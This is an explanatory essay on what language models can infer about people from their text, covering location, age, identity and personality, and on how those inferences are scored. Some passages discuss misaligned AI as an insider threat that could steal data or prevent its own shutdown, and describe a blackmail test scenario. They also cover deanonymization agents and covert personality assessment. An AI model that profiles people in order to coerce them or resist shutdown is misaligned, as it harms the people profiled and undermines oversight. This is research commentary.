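# What language models can infer about people from their writing, and whether it can replace knowing them in person

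## What is being inferred, and how is a guess about a person scored?

Attribute inference is the practice of guessing a fact about a writer, such as city or age, that the text does not state outright. From 2013 to 2018, entrants in a yearly competition called PAN trained programs on labelled examples to work out the gender or age of writers, often from their tweets. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have since made that training unnecessary, so anyone can paste in a stranger's posts and ask for a guess. Staab, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested this in *Beyond Memorization* (2023), using Reddit profiles to infer eight attributes, including income and place of birth.

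Organisations now give the same kind of model their own mail, chat and documents to read, and the interesting facts there are rarely people's ages and cities. An employee of fifteen years knows who keeps confidences, who resents the boss and who needs money. She learned this by working beside these people, and much of it may never have been written down. How much of it could a model recover when it has mainly the organisation's written record?

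### Why the question comes up in the debate over AI risk

The worry is about a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from what its developers or users intended. To steal data or prevent its own shutdown, such a model might well need someone to approve a request or ignore what it is doing. Governments already plan for employees who abuse their position in this way. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an insider as a person with authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, including its personnel. CISA's *Insider Threats 101* (2024) adds that the harm can come from a "special understanding of an organization" as well as from access.

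*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, applies this vocabulary to AI models inside the US government. It describes their risk as "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human staff because the models have access to classified networks and can act on their own. But the special understanding it refers to is of defence systems, agencies and their weak points. The memo offers no evidence on whether a model also understands the individual people who work there, which is a separate claim.

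Sceptics about an AI takeover think a clever machine would lack this kind of knowledge about other people, and that reasoning well would not make up for it. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, an essay from late 2023, argues that more computing power reliably helps in chess, where both players see the whole board, but that running an organisation depends more on having the right knowledge than on raw brainpower. The essay draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because the knowledge they needed was scattered in pieces, each held by a "man on the spot". The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* makes a similar point about Vladimir Putin, who planned the invasion of Ukraine largely alone, though he needed to know who there would collaborate and who would fight.

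Part of that argument weakens once a company connects a model to its mail server. Understanding AI places the missing knowledge in "the brains and private databases" of people and organisations, and the model can now read one of those databases. It still can't read people's brains, so the dispute depends on how much of what people know about each other ends up in what they write.

*Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 post from the MATS research programme, compares a deceptive AI to a con artist, who has to keep the victim's trust for months and can lose it with a single unbelievable claim. Keeping that trust takes a detailed picture of the victim, which text may supply. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested a related fear. By the company's account, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), it gave Claude control of an email account with access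 to all of a fictional firm's emails, in a scenario that left room for blackmail. It compared such a model to a trusted coworker who turns against the employer. Because the firm was fictional, the test doesn't show how often real office email contains a usable secret. It also doesn't show whether a model could tell which employee would give in.

### Four things a model might infer, and how to check them

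Checking a guess requires ground truth, an independent record to compare it with. The quality of that record depends heavily on what the model is guessing.

Guesses about personal facts are the easiest to score, because documents such as passports and payroll files can confirm them, but researchers seldom have those documents. Staab and colleagues labelled their Reddit profiles by reading them, so a model's score on that data measures agreement with careful human readers. *Language Models Model Us* relies on what users of the dating site OKCupid entered about themselves, and people have reasons to understate their age on a dating site. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) finds the same weakness in the earlier studies it reviews, which use scraped or synthetic text with labels that come from the writers or from another model. The problem is worse for office email, because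 the best-known public collection, from the bankrupt energy company Enron, generally comes without attribute labels.

There is no official record of personality to check a guess against. Psychologists commonly describe personality with the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and guesses are usually scored against a questionnaire that the person fills in. If a model rates somebody as disagreeable and the questionnaire result differs, the model may have misread the person or the person may have rated himself too favorably, and the score is the same either way.

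The two people in a relationship may see it differently. An organisation chart records who reports to whom, but not whose advice the director takes or who would cover for whom. Researchers can ask everyone to name the colleagues they trust, but Anna may name Ben without Ben naming her, and some people will not mention the relationship that matters most. Message counts can also mislead, since two friends who share an office may hardly write to each other.

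Ground truth is weakest for vulnerabilities, the circumstances or dispositions that make a person easier to deceive, persuade or coerce. Records exist for some circumstances, such as a debt or a diagnosis, but two employees who owe the same sum may respond differently to a bribe. A claim that someone is vulnerable is a claim about what that person would do under pressure. Researchers cannot ethically test this directly by applying real pressure, so they use stand-ins, such as a questionnaire on gullibility or a click on a fake phishing email.

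Researchers tend to study the traits for which they have labelled data. *Language Models Model Us* tests gender, age and similar categories only because datasets pair these with free text, and it describes personality, credulity and trust as much more important. A model's high score on age is therefore weak evidence that it can infer resentment or loyalty.

### Stated, implied, or merely typical

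A model can arrive at a right answer in different ways. Sometimes the text states the fact, as in "I turned 41 last week". Sometimes the text implies it. Staab and colleagues give the example of a commuter who complains about waiting for a hook turn, a traffic manoeuvre particularly associated with Melbourne. Another of their examples is a Swiss student who mentions "obligatory RS" before university. RS is the army's recruit school, compulsory only for men, so the student is very probably male. Sometimes the text contains nothing relevant, and the model falls back on what is typical of similar people, guessing that a nurse is a woman or that someone called Nakamura lives in Japan.

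Strictly speaking, inference covers only what is implied or typical, but studies often include what the writer states. Staab and colleagues' five-step hardness scale begins with comments in which the writer almost states the answer, such as having a master's degree "in my pocket".

*Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma, 2026) tests whether a model gives away a personal detail it was told to keep vague. A detail counts as disclosed if the output names it or contains facts that lead to it. For example, forty-five years of work experience implies that someone is late in life, and designing "individualized education programs" implies that they are a special-education teacher. A country of residence guessed from a surname does not, in principle, count as disclosed.

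The line between what a text implies and what is only typical of people who write such things is blurry, since a tourist can complain about a hook turn too. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) notes that inferences from indirect evidence are probabilistic and can rest on stereotypes or the model's own bias. It adds that a biased guess is still a privacy risk, which seems right because an employer may act on it. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026), which covers models that listen to speech, separates evidence in the recording from statistical priors, the frequencies a model learned in training.

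The distinction matters more for the insider question than for privacy in general. Suppose a department has twelve accountants of similar age and background. A guess based on what is typical of accountants would be the same for all twelve, whereas a long-serving colleague knows which one is bitter.

### How to score the guesses

On a forum where 70% of the writers are men, a program that guesses "male" for everyone is right 70% of the time without reading a single post. The base rate, which is how common a trait is in a group, determines how often such a guess is right. A model that scores 75% on this forum has gained five percentage points by reading the posts.

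Even a model's gain over the base rate can be misleading, because accuracy depends on both how well the model tells the classes apart and how strongly it favours one answer. Comparing the constant guesser with two models that read the posts illustrates this.

| On a forum with 70% men | Answers "male" for men | Answers "male" for women | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guesser | 100% | 100% | 70% | 0 points |
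| Model A | 85% | 35% | 79% | 50 points |
| Model B | 60% | 10% | 69% | 50 points |

Model B is less accurate than the program that reads nothing. By the gap in the last column, it separates men from women as well as model A does, but it leans towards "female". Someone who noticed the lean could correct for it, but no correction can get information from a program that always gives the same answer. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) uses the same gap for yes/no questions about things like a person's diagnosis. The gap is the rate of "yes" when the truth is yes, minus the rate of "yes" when the truth is no.

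Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, takes the problem further, for whole batches of questions about a person or a firm. Some answers have support in the record, meaning that the record states or entails them, and others do not. The usual accuracy score then breaks up as follows:

accuracy = leakage rate × reading accuracy + lucky guesses

The leakage rate is the share of questions whose answers the record supports, and reading accuracy is the share of those that the model gets right. Lucky guesses are correct answers to unsupported questions, as a share of all questions. Suppose there are 100 questions about a company's staff and its mail supports 40 of the answers. One model gets 30 of these 40 right, guesses the typical answer for the other 60 and gets 24 of them right. Its overall accuracy is 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.24, or 54%. A second model reads the mail better, getting 36 of the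 40 right, but its overall accuracy is only 36% because it declines to answer the other 60. The scheme is strict, because it treats a well-founded hunch that the record doesn't entail, like the one about Melbourne, the same as a blind guess.

Where many answers are possible, studies often let the model make several guesses. If it guesses Leeds, Sheffield and Manchester, in that order, for a writer who lives in Sheffield, it is wrong under top-1 accuracy and right under top-3. Top-3 accuracy is informative for cities but nearly worthless for marital status with four options, where three different random guesses succeed 75% of the time. Scorers also have to decide how close a guess must be to count as correct. Staab and colleagues accept a precise age within five years of the truth, and they count "Ohio" for someone from Cleveland separately, as less precise.

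Some studies have the model give probabilities instead of a single answer and grade them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between those probabilities and the truth. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. *Language Models Model Us* uses a version in which a model that puts 80% on "female" scores 0.08 if the author is a woman and 1.28 if the author is a man. An even split scores 0.5 either way.

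Personality is measured on a scale, so researchers report a correlation, r, which runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship. If four employees score 10, 20, 30 and 40 for extraversion on a questionnaire and a model gives them 55, 60, 65 and 70, then r is 1, even though every number the model gave is wrong. If r is 0.3 and both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the model will put two randomly chosen employees in the right order about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. At r = 0.5, the order will be right two times in three.

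For rare traits, precision and recall are more useful than plain accuracy. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 employees are in serious money trouble, and a model flags 50 people, 10 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 20%, and its recall, the share of the real cases it found, is 50%. Some papers combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which is about 29% here. The model's accuracy, the share of all 1,000 people it classifies correctly, is 95%, which is lower than the 98% it would get by flagging nobody.

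Whether precision or recall matters more depends on who is using the guesses. A welfare officer who wants to offer help cares about recall and can accept some awkward conversations. Someone looking for a single person to bribe can ignore recall, since one name is enough. But at 20% precision, four out of five approaches go to the wrong person, and any of those four people may report the attempt.

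## How accurately can models infer location, age and other personal facts?

Research on this question with large language models largely starts from a Reddit experiment by Staab and colleagues, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They randomly sampled 520 public profiles and kept 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016, from forums where people are likely to reveal things about themselves. To avoid sharing strangers' private details with contractors, team members read every profile themselves and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. This took about 112 hours, or 13 minutes per profile.

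The team then gave the same task to nine models, with no extra training for it. They used a fixed template to show the model each person's comments and ask for three guesses per attribute, best guess first, along with its reasoning. For attributes with a limited set of answers, such as relationship status, they listed the options.

GPT-4 guessed Melbourne from the hook turn mentioned in the comment. The writer probably lives in or near the city, because although a tourist could mention a hook turn too, this writer complains about a "nasty intersection on my commute" and about always getting stuck there, which makes it a regular trip to work. The comment names no place, so a program that deletes place names would leave it unchanged.

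GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, got 85.5% of the labelled facts right with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. Meta's much smaller Llama 2 7B managed 51%, and the 70B version of the same model 66%. GPT-4's results varied a lot by attribute:

| Attribute | Labels scored | As a share of the 520 profiles | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 54% | 97.8% |
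| Place of birth | 41 | 8% | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 32% | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 45% | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 23% | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 14% | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 22% | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 8% | 62.5% |

Sex and relationship status raise the overall figure because they make up 42% of the labels and are easier to guess, with only a few possible answers each. If all eight attributes counted equally, the average would be 81%. The accuracies are also not adjusted for base rates, so the 97.8% for sex may overstate the model's ability. The result for location is more impressive, because the model had to name a place without a list to choose from. Accuracy was lowest for income, partly because GPT-4 tended to put people with no income in the "low income" bracket. One of its first two guesses was correct in 87% of those cases.

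The team estimates that the model was 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than the human labellers. At that speed, it would do 112 hours of human reading in about half an hour.

### What the 85% leaves out

Because the labels came from human readers, the team could score guesses only about facts those readers had found. It also dropped 118 labels about which the labellers were less than "quite certain". Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 facts, and the test covers 1,066 of them. GPT-4 got roughly 910 right, or about 22% of all 4,160. The real share is probably higher, because some of its unscored guesses must have been right.

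So the experiment can't show that a model is better overall than its labellers at inferring personal facts. A model would get no credit for spotting a clue they had missed, and it would get credit for repeating one of their mistakes. But the labellers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web for the hardest cases, while the models saw only the comments. The labellers needed the forum's name (r/Houston, for example) to settle 51 of the labels. GPT-4 got many of those right from the comments alone, so in those cases it inferred more from the text than the labellers had.

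Accuracy also depends on the kind of clue. GPT-4 did better on comments that the labellers rated level 4 on their five-step hardness scale than on those rated level 3. Staab and colleagues' explanation is that level-4 comments often depend on an obscure fact that a human has to look up, such as the name of a local drink, whereas level-3 comments take more reasoning. A model trained on much of the public web has a large advantage with facts like these, but not with the nicknames, running jokes and abbreviations of a particular company, unless the company's own files explain them.

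Older people write more formally on average, so a model can score well on age in ordinary data just by assuming that polished prose comes from an adult. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tests for this using texts that run against the stereotype, from writers whose age is on record. In this small case study, six frontier models misjudged an author's age, and their confidence didn't track whether they were right. GPT-4's 78% accuracy on age may reflect a good deal of this kind of guessing. That hardly matters on Reddit, but it matters a lot for a bright seventeen-year-old or an employee who writes unlike others her age.

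### Made-up people and real phones

Staab and colleagues never released their Reddit profiles, because the profiles belong to real people. Later studies have mostly used invented ones. The best-known collection is SynthPAI, which covers the same eight attributes and five levels of difficulty. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) used it in *Beyond PII* and describe it as synthetic comments paired with attributes that language models can reliably infer.

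Scores on SynthPAI call for caution, since a set of inferable facts can't show how often ordinary writing contains any. Some of the clues also fit more than one answer. In one comment, a person who has just turned 30 remarks that "folks respected me driving them around more", and the correct answer is that this person is a taxi driver. A human reader might equally think of a chauffeur, a bus driver or a friend who owns a car, but only "taxi driver" matches the invented profile. In another comment, somebody passes on a ghost story about the Residenz, a palace in Munich, and the correct location is Munich, though many visitors must tell the same story back home.

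A better check is to ask the people themselves. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) did this in the Harvard-led study *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*. They paid 465 American smartphone owners to install an app called Priva-See, which read their contacts, calendar and current location, plus ten photos it selected as likely to be revealing. Two open-weight models from Meta, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, generated guesses about each person's health, money, politics, relationships and other matters. A further step selected the five guesses that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right, and the phone's owner then rated them.

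The participants rated 48.8% of the guesses as accurate and 16.7% as somewhat accurate. They rated 13.1% as somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate, so they judged almost a third (30.9%) to be wrong to some degree. Some of the correct guesses were very personal. The system correctly guessed that one participant had ADHD and took Concerta for it, and that another was looking for an alternative after problems with her birth control.

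These figures probably overstate the system's accuracy. About a quarter of the guesses concerned location, and the app had the phone's GPS position. Roughly another quarter were about "you or someone close to you", which is hard to get wrong because most people are close to somebody with a health problem. The system also chose what to guess about, and nobody counted the facts it missed, so the score measures precision but not recall. Radway and colleagues compare the system with commercial data brokers, who in an earlier study got age bracket and gender right 24.4% of the time. That comparison is loose because the brokers were scored on two fixed attributes, while the system could choose its own.

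The team reasonably thinks its figures are too low. Both models were well behind the best available by 2026, the computing had to finish within three minutes, and ten photos are a small part of what most phones hold. A company with better models, more computing time and more photos would probably do better.

More computing may not fix the most common mistakes. When participants explained what was wrong with the bad guesses and the reasoning behind them, a third of the errors they described were about income. The models often assumed that a person earned the average income of their neighbourhood. Guesses based on what is typical can be expected to fail for people who differ from their neighbours. These participants were poorer than the US population as a whole (28.7% earned under $25,000 a year, against 8.2% nationally), so the guesses were often too high.

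Another 19% of the errors were about time, such as guesses that had once been true but no longer were. In about 12% of the errors, the guess was true of somebody else. A photo of a person next to a horse led to the guess that the phone's owner rode, but the person in the photo was her daughter. One participant said that her husband was the one with the high income. *InferPriv* (2026), a test in which a model guesses something private about a writer from a single outgoing message, instructs the model to distinguish the writer from relatives.

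Office records would produce the same mix-ups. An executive assistant's calendar, for example, can include someone else's medical appointments. Calendars were still among the better sources in the Priva-See study. Participants rated 59.3% of the guesses as accurate when the model's reasoning cited calendar entries or reminders, compared with 53.9% when it cited contacts.

Models can also guess at a person's state of mind. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues had 18 regular ChatGPT users judge 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their own chat histories. In the paper's example of the method, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave note and adds that she can still send a client handoff tonight. The system proposes, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill. That sounds plausible, but employment records could not confirm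 it. The participants were more curious than alarmed. They objected mainly when an inference seemed to misrepresent them, or when it correctly revealed something they would rather have kept hidden.

### From a handful of facts to a name

A few personal facts are often enough to identify someone. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of Americans. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), which cites her estimate, tests whether models can do all the work of getting from pseudonymous writing to a real name. Until recently, people had to do much of that work by hand. For example, Lermen and colleagues report that Du and colleagues (2025) built AI agents that extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85 to 92% accuracy, but the researchers still searched LinkedIn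 manually for the account holders.

The new study automated the search. The team took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn page. They wrote up what each user's posts revealed, removed names, handles and links, and gave the description to an AI agent with web access. The agent named the right person in 226 cases (67%), the wrong person in 25, and no one in the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, it identified between 25% and 52% of the people, and between 72% and 90% of the names it gave were correct.

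A more realistic trial used Anthropic's published, partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues picked the 33 scientists who talked about their past research. The agent proposed a name for 11 of them, and the team believes nine were right. In the other two cases, the transcript contradicted something in the named scientist's academic profile. The team calls the true rate uncertain because it didn't have the scientists' confirmed identities and had to check each match by hand.

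The Hacker News users were easier to find than most people who write under a pseudonym. They had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they weren't hiding, and they had probably written for years without watching what they revealed. The clean-up also left in employers, universities and the names of acquaintances. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the 67% to be too high for the average account, but they argue that the rate of wrong names should carry over, since a well-calibrated system should not misidentify people more often elsewhere.

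That argument needs a qualification, which their own formula supplies. Suppose a system searches a pool of known people for the owner of an account, and the owner may or may not be in the pool. Then

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts whose owner is in the pool. T is the share of those accounts that the system matches correctly, and M is the share that it matches to the wrong person. F is how often it names somebody when the owner isn't in the pool. A system with T at 50% and both M and F at 5% has a precision of 91% if every owner is in the pool, but only 50% if one owner in ten is.

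Most of the experiments in the paper assume that every owner is in the pool. For one experiment without that assumption, the paper reports that the method could still identify about 9% of the findable accounts at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. This is hard to accept at face value, because 90% precision at those odds requires fewer than about one false match per million unmatched accounts, and the team tested around 5,000. The team must have seen no false matches among them at the strictest setting. But a system that makes one false match in 5,000 would often produce the same result, and its precision at those odds would be about 4%.

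False matches aren't random, either. In an audit of authorship tools summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Wyss and Overdorf (2025) removed the true author from the list of candidates, and the classifier tended to pick somebody from the same demographic group as the true author.

When matching LinkedIn pages to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, the system still linked 45% of them with 99% precision. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, linked 0.1%. More writing made matching easier. In a test that matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, the system found 3% of users who mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who mentioned ten or more.

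Lermen and colleagues see the change as mainly a reduction in time and money. They write that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues but would need hours, while the agent takes minutes and costs one to four dollars per profile. Most people used to be protected because nobody would go to that trouble over them.

More recent evidence suggests that models are not only cheaper than human investigators but can also identify writers whom an investigator probably couldn't at any price. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single piece of writing and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of suspects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 55% of about 15,000 confidential, never-published peer reviews that 3,342 people wrote for a machine-learning conference in 2020.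 It also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments.

The model can do this because its training data included other writing by the same people. Desai and colleagues asked it how familiar it was with each reviewer's name, on a scale from 0 to 3. It identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it recognised 69% of comments from users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, and 2% of comments from users with none. Its confidence was also a fairly good guide to its accuracy. On the recent public texts, 87% of the answers it gave with at least 25% confidence were right.

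Models' ability to recognise writers also complicates any repeat of the 2023 experiment. Staab and colleagues checked whether their models had memorised the Reddit comments and found nothing beyond a few common links and quotations. But a model can recognise a writer without having memorised the text it is given. If a 2026 model scored 95% on the same profiles, some of that score might come from recognising the accounts, so it could overstate how well the model infers facts about strangers.

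Most people have published too little to be recognized from a single text, and inside a company every email already carries its sender's name. But an employee may keep her debts and her opinion of the boss out of her work email and write about both at length under a pseudonym. A model that linked the two accounts would have a second record of her, which her employer doesn't hold and which may be franker than anything in her work email. Lermen and colleagues mention that hostile groups could use such methods to pick out important employees and approach them online, but they didn't test this.

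### Can writers hide the clues?

People need to recognize which personal facts their writing reveals before they can hide them. In mid-2025, Wang and colleagues tested this ability in 240 American adults. Each participant read four SynthPAI comments, each revealing one attribute, and rated how likely a model was to infer each of the eight attributes. Two of the five possible answers, "likely" and "very likely", counted as yes. Participants identified the revealed attribute 48% of the time, compared with the 40% expected from random answers.

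Participants noticed most of the clues to location and relationship status, but only 21% recognised when a comment gave away the writer's occupation. People who used chatbots every day did no better than the rest. The results look better on a second score that also gives credit for ruling out the wrong attributes, with participants getting 0.58 compared with 0.40 for random clicking. But a participant who answered "very unlikely" to everything would get 0.50.

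The participants then learned which attribute the comment revealed and tried to rewrite the comment to hide it. A model could no longer infer the attribute from 28% of their rewrites, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's when it was given the same simple instruction. Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces personal details, succeeded 24% of the time with placeholders and 12% with vaguer wording, counting only comments in which it found something to replace.

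The ghost story from Munich shows why this is difficult. ChatGPT changed the Residenz to "a famous palace" but left in the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and a model could still work out the city. One participant wrote about a "local ghost story spot" where an "executed man" walks around, which was vague enough to hide the city. When Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", hardly any clue was left, so the model relied on what is typical. It still guessed that the writer was married, on the grounds that people who mention their family are often at an age when they would be.

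Most people rephrased the comment, which was the least effective approach. In a sample of 124 rewrites, rephrasing worked 37% of the time, compared with 63% for cutting words, 67% for making a detail more general and 71% for adding ambiguity. The sample was chosen to include similar numbers of successes and failures, so these rates are higher than people achieve in practice, and the ranking is more informative than the percentages. The ranking fits the hook-turn example, where the clue is the manoeuvre, however the sentence is worded.

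Standard anonymisation software has the same weakness. Staab and colleagues ran their Reddit comments through a commercial Microsoft tool, set to remove every place, organisation, date, age, number and type of person it could detect. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% but was still 55%. For the attributes the tool was supposed to cover, it helped most where the writer had more or less stated the answer. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest comments, and from 69% to 62% on the hardest. The hardest group contains only 13 labels, so that difference is a single answer.

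*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines two methods to stop language models from inferring personal attributes from text. In the first, one model guesses an attribute, explains its reasoning step by step and picks out the words that most influenced the guess. Another model rewrites those passages, and the process repeats. The second method leaves the text alone and adds a short string at the end, found by trial and error, that makes a model respond with something like "I cannot answer that". For models that answer anyway, a variant of the string pushes them towards a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman.

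On open-weight models, the two methods together cut accuracy from around 50% to below 5%, but much of that drop depends on the added string. Finding the string requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Google don't fully share, so only the rewriting is available for their models. Yan and colleagues report that rewriting alone beats earlier anonymisers on those models, though accuracy stays well above 5%. The string also makes the model refuse to answer without removing the clues from the text, so anyone who notices it at the end of a comment can delete it and ask again.

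Rewriting a text also gives its author some protection against being identified. Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of texts while keeping their meaning, then asked two models to identify the writers. On a small set of confidential peer reviews, accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15%. On Reddit comments, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 17% to 10%. Rewriting protected well-known authors the least. Of 34 stories by writers very familiar to Opus 5.5, the model named the correct author for 32 before the rewriting and for 27 or 28 afterward.

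So far, models have rarely refused such requests. In 2023, Google's models declined about 11% of the requests to profile a Reddit user, Anthropic's about 3% and Meta's none. Upsetting topics in the comments seem to have triggered many of Google's refusals. Three years later, in the study by Desai and colleagues, the two Claude models refused to name an author less than 2% of the time, and no other model refused more often. Lermen and colleagues doubt that better filters would help much, because identifying someone consists of steps that look harmless, such as summarising a profile or ranking a list of candidates.

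The defences available to writers also work only if they use them before the text gets out. Deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models that have already trained on them. An employee whose company connects a model to its mail server has a similar problem, because the archive already holds years of messages that she wrote for colleagues and never thought to disguise.

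## How well can models infer personality?

To test whether a model can infer personality, researchers usually collect Big Five questionnaire answers and writing from the same people. The model reads each person's writing and rates them on the five traits, for example from 1 to 5. For each trait, the researchers then correlate the model's ratings with the questionnaire scores across all the writers.

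Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, ran an early version of this test. Their 1,000 Facebook users had completed a 100-item questionnaire through the MyPersonality app, which operated from 2007 to 2012. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read each user's latest 200 status updates, around 3,400 words, and rated the user's traits zero-shot, meaning without examples or special training. The correlation between these ratings and the questionnaire scores, averaged across traits, was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, or 0.29 overall. An earlier program that other researchers had trained on Facebook posts with known questionnaire scores averaged 0.37.

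A model could get such a result just by inferring the writer's sex and age and assigning the typical traits. Both models showed signs of stereotyping, rating women as more open, conscientious and extraverted than men, though the users' own questionnaires showed no such difference. But the correlations hardly changed when Peters and Matz rescaled the ratings separately for men and women, and for younger and older users, so the models were also detecting differences within those groups.

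### How good is the questionnaire, and how good are friends?

A questionnaire score depends on how well people know themselves and how candidly they answer, as *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives* (2026) points out. Short questionnaires also add random error. The ten-item version used in several of these studies has only two questions per trait, so misreading one can move someone's score by a point on a five-point scale.

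Friends and relatives don't match people's self-reports very closely either. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (2026) cites meta-analyses in which people's reports of their own psychological symptoms correlate at 0.43 to 0.45 with reports from those who know them. In the study, models' scores based on a few minutes of spoken diary correlated with self-reports at 0.42 on average. These figures are for symptoms such as anxiety, so they are only a rough guide to the Big Five.

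When a friend's view of someone differs from that person's questionnaire answers, the friend may be right. A man who bullies his staff may sincerely think of himself as easy-going. He will tick the agreeable answers, and his diary will describe how patient he was with difficult people. A model that reads the diary is working from the same self-image that shaped his answers. Its rating of him can therefore match his questionnaire score better than his wife's does, yet be a less accurate account of how he treats people. An insider's knowledge, like the wife's, comes mostly from seeing how people behave.

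### What a correlation is worth for judging one person

Suppose both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and the model only has to decide whether somebody is above or below the group's median on a trait. The chance that it agrees with the questionnaire is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. To see why, imagine each person as an arrow pointing in a random direction on a flat page, and draw two lines through the centre at an angle θ, where cos θ = r. The person's two scores are how far the arrow reaches along each line. One score is above the median and the other below it only when the arrow points into one of two wedges, each of angle θ, so the chance of disagreement is θ/π. A higher correlation brings the lines closer together and narrows the wedges.

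At r = 0.25, the model puts 58% of people on the correct side of the median, and at r = 0.443 it puts 65% there, compared with 50% by chance. A friend whose judgement correlates at 0.44 with the questionnaire would also be right about 65% of the time, so matching friends by this measure is not a very demanding standard.

Someone who wants to know whom to trust or pressure usually cares about the extremes, such as the least conscientious tenth of a department, which is 20 people in a department of 200. Of the 20 people the model rates lowest, about four will also be among the 20 with the lowest questionnaire scores if the ratings and scores correlate at r = 0.25, and about six if they correlate at r = 0.443. Picking 20 people at random would find about two, so the model does better than chance, but most of the people it identifies are still the wrong ones.

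### Studies that disagree

*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) reports the best-known positive result, which came from a chatbot that asked questions. In the study, 566 Americans each sent 15 messages to a chatbot built on GPT-4 and then filled in a 60-item questionnaire. Each person used one of three versions of the bot, assigned at random. One was instructed to work out the user's Big Five traits without revealing this, another was instructed to get to know the user as if meeting for the first time, and the third had only the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant.

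GPT-4 then rated everyone from the transcripts. The correlation averaged 0.443 for people who had talked to the covert assessor, 0.218 for those who had talked to the acquaintance and 0.117 for those who had used the assistant. Users found the covert assessor about as natural and pleasant as the acquaintance.

A smaller University of Tartu study, *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), also used conversation. Its 33 participants each had 20 short chats with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions such as how they had handled a recent mistake. Correlations between the chat-based scores and a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. With so few people, though, a measured correlation of 0.38 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64.

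Recorded interviews gave much worse results. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews with 555 American adults, including firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people recruited after an injury or trauma, and first-year students. The interviewers asked about the previous day and then about topics such as coping with stress. 518 of the adults had also completed a ten-item personality questionnaire. GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model each rated them from the transcripts. The highest correlation with the questionnaire scores was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model got above 0.15 on any of the other four traits.

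Yet the ratings were very stable. Agreement between repeated runs ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 across the five traits, where 1 is perfect agreement. An employer who asked the same model again would therefore get a similar rating, but wouldn't learn whether it was accurate.

In the interview study, models sorted people into low, medium and high on each trait, and they matched the questionnaire about as often as chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was close to zero. The models were usually within one category of the questionnaire more than 70% of the time, but a program that answered "medium" for everyone would be within one category 100% of the time.

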